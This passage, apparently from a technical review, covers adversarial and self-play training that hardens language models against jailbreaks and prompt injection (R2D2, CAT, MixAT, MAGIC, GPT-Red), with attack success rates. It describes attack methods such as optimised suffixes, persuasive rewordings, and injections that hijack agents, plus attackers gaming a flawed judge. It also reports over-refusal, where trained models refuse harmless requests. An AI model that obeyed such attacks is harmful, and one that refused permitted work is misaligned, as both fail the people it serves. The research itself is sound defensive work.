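3. In the outer loop, the training program holds the altered prompt fixed and updates the model so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. The same update usually includes harmless prompts with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

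The next step attacks the updated model. The loss has one term for each of the three aims:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward the refusal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{helpful answers}}$$

The away term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term from −4.6 to −9.2, even though the answer was already unlikely. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report that this term tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it was pushed too low. They therefore flattened the toward and away terms beyond set thresholds. Hu and colleagues later improved robustness by removing the thresholds. To protect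 helpfulness, they used a KL penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts.

### R2D2 changes the words

The original results for the main methods come from models released in 2023 and 2024, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters. These results are useful for comparing the methods but provide little evidence about current chatbots.

A gradient shows how to make small changes to numbers, but text changes by a whole word or word fragment at a time. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GCG, an attack that uses gradients to guide its search for a prompt suffix. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too long to repeat at every training step.

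R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes, rather than restarting the gradient-based search from scratch each time. At each training step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of the search on them and trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Training a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters using R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. GCG's attack success rate was 5.9% against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The trained model seemed to have lost little conversational ability, scoring 6.0 on a ten-point test, compared with 6.5 for a similar Mistral model.

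That test missed severe over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 simple, harmless requests in the style of the harmful training prompts, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. Apparently it had learned to refuse commands, because most of the harmful training prompts were commands. Multiple-choice benchmarks also missed the problem, since researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat.

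### CAT and CAPO change the vectors

A language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings directly. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attack, but the inner loop now needs only a few ordinary gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps and kept each embedding within a small distance of its starting point.

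*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that one R2D2 attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, while one CAT attack takes 20. It puts the total at 166 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO, the preference version of CAT. The paper's headline saving of 299 times compares R2D2 with CAPO and assumes 2,000 R2D2 training steps, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. The gap in GPU time is much smaller, since *MixAT* reports 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

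On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the attack success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5% and that of AutoDAN, another automated attack, from 65% to zero. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%. The effect on over-refusal varied between models. Mistral still answered all 40 simple harmless requests, but the share answered by the smaller Phi-3-Mini fell from 97.5% to 65%.

CAPO replaces the three-part loss with one from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. With $\theta_0$ as the original model's parameters, it minimises

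$$\Big( \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \Big)^2$$

The first two terms measure how far the model has moved towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for that movement is 2. At this target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was in the original model without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages further movement, so CAPO needs no separate set of harmless prompts.

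On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the ASR of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the simple harmless requests. CAPO did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on other models in 2026. The average ASR over four types of attack was 44.1% on Mistral and 22.6% on Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained two models with the CAPO loss but no attacker. GCG's attack success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, each a change of one request out of 40. With the attacker, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini. The gain in this experiment came from the attacks, not the loss function, although the researchers did not try reweighting the fixed prompts.

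### Latent adversarial training changes the activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations, the vectors its layers compute from the embeddings. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features, so a perturbation there might stand in for many differently worded prompts. An earlier version by Casper and colleagues was untargeted, meaning the attacker only steered the model away from the desired answer.

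In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the attacker steer the model towards a specific harmful answer, using separate perturbations at four layers. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. For Llama 3, the researchers compared the original model with two trained versions. One had refusal training that used the toward and away terms but no attacker, and the other added attacks on both embeddings and activations.

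| ASR on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Refusal training, no attacker | Refusal training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Fixed data helped much more here than in the CAPO experiment. Refusal training without an attacker accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks. Against PAIR, however, it made the model worse, and only the version trained with attacks improved on the original. Llama 3 had already been through extensive safety training, which may explain the larger benefit from fixed data.

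On Llama 2, the combined method required about nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 required more than 6,500 times as many. The combined method used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2.

The trained Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written by GPT-4, but it did worse on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *MixAT*'s evaluation, the released latent-trained Llama 3 refused 36% of these prompts, compared with 2% for the original model.

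### MixAT changes both words and vectors

CAT's weakness against PAIR suggests that small perturbations of a plain request's embeddings don't cover elaborate rewordings of the request. In half of the training batches, MixAT first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase written by a language model, then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs the plain request, as CAT does.

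For that paper, Dékány and colleagues trained or downloaded Zephyr models for all of these methods and ran the same attacks on each. The best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) below covers plain requests and six kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest prompts refused.

| Training | What the attacker changes | Estimated cost | Best-of-all ASR | Over-refusal |
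|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 1% |
| R2D2 | Suffix | $192 | 77.5% | 66% |
| CAT | Embeddings | $20 | 67.5% | 50% |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations | $8 | 52.5% | 62% |
| Paraphrases only | Wording | $9 | 77.5% | 6% |
| MixAT | Wording and embeddings | $11 | 15% | 26% |
| MixAT with GCG | Wording, suffix and embeddings | $80 | 7.5% | 44% |

Latent adversarial training was hard to tune on this model. Another version refused only 7% of the harmless prompts but had a best-of-all attack success rate of 97.5%.

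MixAT is clearly the best of the methods that need little compute on Zephyr, but its advantage is less clear on Llama 3. There, its best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) was 25%, compared with 40% for the released latent-trained model, but it refused 60% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 36% for that model. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, its ASR was 7.5% and it refused 53% of the XSTest prompts. Some of MixAT's robustness therefore probably comes from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

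Training on paraphrases uses no gradient-based attacker, so the paraphrase row is relevant to whether red teaming can be replaced. This training cut the success rate of the same kind of paraphrase from 87.5% to 2.5% with little over-refusal, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. Training on existing examples of one attack type can protect a model well against that type but poorly against others.

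Dékány and colleagues also tested a static version of MixAT, which generates all its attacks on the original model before training starts. Its best-of-all ASR was 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3, roughly double that of the normal version. A developer who collected attacks once and then reweighted them would have the same problem, because the attacks would no longer fit the model as it changed.

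### Why perturbed vectors help against changed words

CAT trains a model on inputs that no user could enter, yet it also works against real text. This is partly because the layers after the embedding receive only vectors, so a different word is just a larger change of the same kind. If a model refuses throughout a region of vectors, it also refuses any real prompt whose vectors lie in that region. But CAT's perturbations are small, and a different word will usually lie outside the region it trained on, so this doesn't fully explain CAT's success.

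Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved a more general connection in a simplified model. Their prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship and a final question, and a one-layer linear version of a transformer (the network design behind language models) has to predict the answer. During training, the attacker may move each example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, it may instead move the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$, which imitates a suffix attack. The error under attack is then at most

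$$O\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\, \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Because $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, training against stronger attacks on the embeddings lowers the upper bound on the damage from attacks on the raw inputs.

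In the trained solution, adversarial training adds a multiple of $\epsilon^2$ inside a matrix inverse, as ridge regression does, and this weakens the model's response to its inputs. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and many examples, it multiplies the response by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\epsilon^2)$. If $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 1, this halves the effect of an attacker's change, but it also makes the model's ordinary predictions half the correct size.

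The theorem shows how protection can carry over from vectors to text, but it doesn't establish that language models gain protection this way. It concerns predicting numbers rather than refusing requests, and it gives only an upper bound on the error.

Fu and Wang tested the idea by adding to CAT a penalty on the spread of the singular values. On Llama 2, this lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with answers of similar quality. On Llama 3.1, quality fell sharply, and one of the six attacks succeeded more often. The experiment weakly supports the theory, because the penalised version also gave the adversarial loss a smaller weight than plain CAT did, and changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

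Their results for plain CAT update the 2024 figures. Training a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters took only 13 to 17 minutes. On a newer Mistral 7B, GCG's average ASR over five attempts fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, and PAIR's fell from 56% to 12.2%. But a judge model preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and only 16% of the time after it. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share fell less, from 91% to 77%.

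In an earlier paper, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used similar theory to examine whether training attacks must be as strong as real ones. They studied attack suffixes, which are harder to resist and take more computation to generate when they are longer. In their linear model, the bound on the error depends on the ratio of the square root of the attack's suffix length to the suffix length used in training, so doubling the training length is enough to cover suffixes four times as long.

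They checked this by training five language models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacking them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with the predicted ratio on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every suffix test. On one model, this training took about 14 hours, compared with 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

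The benefit did not extend in the same way to other types of attack. On Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, training on 20-token suffixes lowered PAIR's ASR from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes lowered it only to 55%. Training on a weak attack can protect against a stronger one of the same type, but defending against a different type may require training on examples of that type.

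### Newer methods look for more varied failures

Targeted methods steer the model towards one fixed harmful answer at a time, so training may cover only a narrow range of failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, use no target answer. Their attacker adds several perturbations at an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes at a later layer, where the researchers expect the refusal decision to form. It looks for perturbations whose shifts are large and different from one another.

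To do this, the attacker maximises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, of a matrix whose columns are the shifts. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so the attacker scores higher by finding a second kind of failure. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under all the perturbations and to keep its original answers to harmless ones. Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, without excessive refusals.

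Hu and colleagues instead widen the set of prompts, using a diffusion language model to write prompts that fit a given harmful answer. Such a model can do this because it can fill in missing text in any position. For each harmful behaviour in the training data, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best against the target model, and run CAT on the resulting 1,600. They report that this makes the model considerably more robust than running CAT on a fixed set of prompts.

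## How does training against a language-model attacker work?

Unlike a gradient-based attacker, which needs access to the target model's parameters, a language model can attack in ordinary sentences using only the target's replies. It can therefore try role-play, persuasion and other rewordings, the kinds of attack that often got past models trained with R2D2 and CAT. But this is slow, because each attempt requires the attacker to write a prompt, the target to reply and a judge to read the reply.

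### One round of the loop

Most current methods follow roughly the same steps. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, run them as follows.

1. The training program draws a request from a dataset. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. The attacker reasons in private about how to disguise the request, then rewrites it.
3. The target model, or defender, answers the rewritten prompt.
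4. A judge model scores the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The defender earns reward for good answers, and the attacker earns reward when the defender gives bad ones.

The program updates one model for a while with the other frozen, then freezes that model and updates the other. Researchers call training both models this way self-play.

The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each gets an advantage of

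$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the attacker writes eight versions of a request and two of them work, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from that request. The two models therefore need to be fairly evenly matched. An attacker that always loses has no direction to improve in, and one with a trick that always works has no reason to look for another.

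In DRO terms, the attacker can choose any distribution of text it can learn to write, rather than only reweighting listed groups. Wen and colleagues also penalize each model's KL divergence from a reference model. This restricts the attacker much as a divergence limit restricts the ambiguity set in DRO, but the attacker can still write prompts that nobody has collected.

### From fixed attackers to self-play

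Perez and colleagues automated the attacks in 2022, and MART (Ge and colleagues, 2023) used automated attacks over multiple rounds to improve the target model. In Self-RedTeam, introduced in 2025, a single model alternates between writing attacks and answering them, and learns from both.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model as both attacker and defender. A judge gives each answer a score $s$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The reward is $(s-1)/4$ for the attack and $(5-s)/4$ for the defence, so the two always sum to 1.

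They also keep a pool of past failures so that the model doesn't forget them. Each prompt $i$ in the pool has a replay priority of

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the defender's latest reward on that prompt, $n_i$ is how often training has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours prompts the model handles badly, and the second favours prompts it has rarely replayed. In a pool of 100, take one prompt with a reward of 0.25 and three replays, and another with a reward of 0.5 and none. With $c = 1$ their priorities are 1.82 and 2.65, so the neglected prompt comes first. With $c = 0.1$ they are 0.86 and 0.71, so the harder one does. Once the model's reward on a prompt passes a threshold, the prompt leaves the pool.

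This is a form of hard-example upweighting in which an attacker keeps adding new examples. Wang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures below are attack success rates (ASR).

| Training | GCG (optimised suffix) | PAIR (model-written rewording) | DAN (human-written role-play) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| R2D2 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
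| CAT | 26.2% | 31.4% | 14.8% |
| MART | 26.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Self-play with replay | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

MART and CAT do about equally well against GCG, but PAIR succeeds less than half as often against MART as against CAT. This fits the earlier evidence that a model best resists the type of attack it was trained on. Self-play did well against GCG, although the self-play attacker didn't use gradients to search for prompts.

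These success rates don't measure over-refusal, which the reward design may encourage. All 5,000 training goals were harmful, and a refusal always earns the full defence reward, so a defender that refused everything would score perfectly.

### Rewarding helpful answers as well

MAGIC addresses this with a second reward, which depends on whether the original request was harmful. The table shows the defender's total if each reward is worth 1 point.

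| Original request | Defender's answer | Safety reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and safe | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of this total, plus a small reward for correct formatting. It can therefore gain by making a harmless request look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse it. The defender has to learn to recognize both harmful requests that look harmless and harmless requests that look harmful.

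MAGIC uses separate models for attack and defence because, according to Wen and colleagues, training one model for both pushes its parameters in opposite directions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports strong results with shared parameters, which suggests that sharing isn't always a serious problem, though the two papers used different tests.

An ordinary safety-trained model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker on a published set of 8,800 disguised harmful prompts covering 20 rewriting strategies. During self-play, the attacker began to combine strategies, such as role-play and translation. Its search still depended heavily on what it had learned from the initial data, so such attackers extend existing red-teaming data but don't entirely replace it.

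On one set of disguised harmful prompts, MAGIC cut the ASR for Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. The judge model that scored this test also supplied the training rewards, so the defender may partly have learned what that judge accepts. A different judge scored the tests in which attackers searched for new prompts against the trained model. In those tests, PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 25%, and the rate for AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers its own strategies, fell from 75% to 55%. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

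Wen and colleagues also prove that the defender answers every prompt safely when the game reaches equilibrium, assuming only that a safe reply, such as a refusal, always exists. But their definition of equilibrium already requires the defender to give the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never writes. Training covers only the prompts the attacker does write, so the theorem is little evidence of how safe a trained model will be.

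### Evolving a list of strategies instead

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an explicit list of about 200 attack strategies instead of training an attacker model. They argue that repeated fine-tuning is costly and can make an attacker forget strategies that used to work. Their system collects new strategies from public sources and creates others by recombining and mutating those on the list, keeping only candidates that succeed often enough against a test model. It can apply up to three strategies in a row, which gives about 8 million possible sequences, and it learns from failed attempts which strategy to try next.

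DARWIN also uses a different defender, a separate filter that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe, so the chatbot stays unchanged. The attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts, and the filter trains on the disguised and original versions together. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all the harmless prompts in six standard datasets.

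DARWIN's attacker had an attack success rate of over 92% against the defender models that Wen and colleagues released. A defender that has kept up with the attacker it trained against can therefore still be very weak against a different one.

### GPT-Red's self-play

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to automate red teaming of its browser agent. GPT-Red applies the same idea at a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and call the result the largest documented safety training run.

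Most of the training concerned prompt injection. Some attacks were indirect, planted in material such as an email or a web page. Others were direct, using a chat message to try to override instructions of higher priority. One round of self-play works like this:

1. The program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of many defender models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a private key.
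3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, sees how it responds and revises them. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack obeys the rules, for example by changing only the part of the page that an outsider could control. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender carry on.
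6. The attacker earns reward if the defender does what the attack asked. The defender earns reward if it resists and also completes the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Requiring the defender to finish its task serves the same purpose as MAGIC's refusal reward, since a model can't earn full reward just by stopping whenever it sees something odd. Letting the attacker revise also matters, because in a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over several queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

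In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward encourages this mode collapse, because repeating one reliable attack is rewarded as much as using ten different ones. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders, especially ones strong against different types of attack, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one experiment they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

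Training the defender alongside the attacker also helped. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but was worse against others, and it was more prone to collapse. In full self-play, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender. When the defender learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped, and the attacker switched to another.

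OpenAI tested the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, with scenarios it hadn't trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), it found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also got a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

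### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Developers could generate a large set of attacks once and only reweight it afterward if a fixed attacker produced training data as good as a learning attacker's. Wallace and colleagues partly tested whether it does in a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections. They trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model that only wrote attacks, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that learned through self-play. On held-out attacks, the defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

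Even the frozen attackers wrote new prompts throughout training, and one of them could adapt its prompts to the current defender. A static attack set can do neither, so it would probably have done even worse. MixAT also suggests this, since its static version had roughly double the best-of-all ASR of the normal version. But Wallace and colleagues didn't test a static set, reweighted or not, and they show their results only as curves, for one type of attack and a fairly small defender.

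MAGIC's comparison is closer to ordinary refusal training and less favourable to the learning attacker. All figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the length-adjusted share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | ASR on disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
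| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Training without an attacker gave a lower ASR than full self-play, partly because the defender refused about half of the harmless disguised prompts. It still answered almost every harmless prompt in XSTest, so a developer who measured over-refusal only on plainly worded prompts would have missed the problem. Training against a frozen attacker largely fixed the refusals of disguised prompts, but the defender became worse at answering plainly worded harmless ones and its answer quality dropped by 10 points.

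So the main benefit of a learning attacker in this experiment was that the model stayed useful. Better fixed data might provide some of the same benefit. Wu and colleagues put the same disguises on harmful and harmless requests, without training against an attacker, and attack success on unfamiliar disguises fell sharply. MAGIC's comparison includes neither this kind of data nor fixed prompts reweighted by the developer.

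### How much did GPT-Red help GPT-5.6?

Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist harder attacks than it had seen in training. They measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against one defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some entire datasets and every agentic coding task.

On these held-out tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. A model can therefore learn something about strong attacks from weaker ones. Hard-example upweighting would have favoured the stronger half of the attacks instead, but Wallace and colleagues didn't train a second model on that half, so their result doesn't show which half is better for training.

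In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model since GPT-5.3 in held-out scenarios from the prompt-injection competition. Its average success rate per attempt fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, though not in these scenarios. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. Those attacks were fixed, and people who could adapt to GPT-5.6 might do better.

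The largest reported gain is against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, a type that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Resistance to these attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. For direct injections in general, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks. The company also tested for over-refusal and suggests that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures.

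### Little of this evidence concerns refusal

Most of the published evidence for GPT-Red is about prompt injection, where the model should ignore the injected instruction and carry on with its task. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill, because the instruction comes from the user and the model has to judge whether to help.

GPT-Red trained on some refusal jailbreaks, in which it tries to steer a conversation towards disallowed help and a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. But Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on these jailbreaks, and they give no success rates for them.

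The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that a very large investment in training against one type of attack, which produced clear gains on that type, added little protection against jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tested the model against attackers that adapt over several turns and found that its resistance to refusal jailbreaks was similar to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, again found resistance comparable to that of recent models. OpenAI warns that this test is noisy and still changing. Earlier models had also been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so these results don't compare GPT-5.6 with an untreated model.

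Refusal improved much more with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to "new training techniques" but doesn't describe them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of the prompts in these tests. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that were quite different from those used in training. The comparison with older models on the fixed tests is less informative, because attackers such as GPT-Red wrote those prompts specifically to beat the older models. OpenAI also reports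 fewer unnecessary refusals.

Astra continued the GPT-Red approach for prompt injection, and its resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It is unclear how much self-play contributed to the improvement in refusal.

### When the judge is wrong or the search is too narrow

An attacker earns reward for whatever the judge counts as a success, whether or not the defender did anything harmful. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, a checking program treated any reply in Chinese as a forbidden use of symbols, so the attacker could succeed just by asking for a reply in Chinese. A defender trained on such cases learns the checker's quirks.

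Refusal jailbreaks need more checks because a harmful answer is harder to define than a leaked password. GPT-Red's training rejects attacks that already contain the dangerous content and merely ask the model to translate or rearrange it. It also rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation. Both rules keep the attacker working on realistic problems, but a mistaken rule could exclude attacks that expose a real weakness.

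A wider set of defenders reduces mode collapse, but the attacker still searches only within the tasks and goals its designers give it. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses, and they plan to keep using human red teams.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports that decision. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without modification. It then strengthened its safeguards until the best attack it had found no longer succeeded on any task in a cybersecurity test. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see how the safety filters classified each message, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI fixed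 the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

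## Can reweighting protect against prompts that are not in the data?

Reweighting adds no prompts to the training data, so any protection against new prompts has to come from how the model generalises. DRO trains for the worst distribution in a set instead of for the data alone, but in most of the reweighting methods described earlier, that distribution still contains only prompts the developer already has.

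### Why the worst case contains no new prompt

KL-DRO lets an imaginary opponent replace the training distribution $P_n$ with another distribution $Q$, as long as the KL divergence between them is finite. For prompts, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_n) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P_n(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible prompt, collected or not. The argument then takes three steps.

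1. A prompt outside the training set has $P_n(x) = 0$.
2. If $Q$ gives that prompt any weight at all, the fraction is infinite, and so is the divergence.
3. The opponent can only use distributions with a finite divergence, so it can never use one that includes the new prompt.

In the appendix to their paper on reweighted adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues rely on the fact that any distribution at finite divergence from the sample gives non-zero probability only to sampled examples. Their method does train on new inputs, but these come from the embedding attack inside the loss, not from the reweighting. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), gives the general version of this fact, which also covers continuous data.

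Reweighting can only change the weight of prompts that are in the data set. In the example below, the data set contains four prompts. A fifth prompt, a jailbreak that nobody has collected, is not in it, and the model does very badly on that prompt.

| Prompt | Loss | Equal weights | Tilted weights | Worst prompt only | 1% on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2475 |
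| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.2475 |
| 5 (not collected) | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average loss | | 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence from equal weights | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.39 | infinite |

The last distribution is almost the same as the training sample, yet KL-DRO excludes it and allows the one that ignores three of the four prompts. Raising the limit on the divergence doesn't help, because no distribution over these four prompts can exceed $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Even with a limit of a million, the worst case would still be 1.5. Training would be the same whether the loss on the fifth prompt were 4 or 40.

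The argument also applies to upweighting hard examples. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) treats this as DRO over lists of $n$ weights, one for each training example, so a new prompt has no weight. CVaR and "Just Train Twice" have the same limitation.

Some other ambiguity sets allow new prompts. Kuhn and colleagues describe one that swaps the two distributions in the KL formula. Under this reversed divergence, the last distribution in the table is 0.01 away from the training sample. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is also 0.01. However, most work with total variation rules out new outcomes.

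Without such a rule, the opponent puts its spare 1% on the prompt with the highest loss out of all possible prompts. To compute the worst case, the developer would have to find that prompt, which is what red teaming tries to do.

### What low worst-group loss guarantees

Group DRO can seem to escape this argument, since a group can stand for a whole kind of prompt and not just the collected examples. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of all prompts in group $g$, such as every role-play jailbreak that users might send, and let $L_g$ be the model's average loss on it. As Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, the loss on any mixture of the groups is the same mixture of their losses. It follows that

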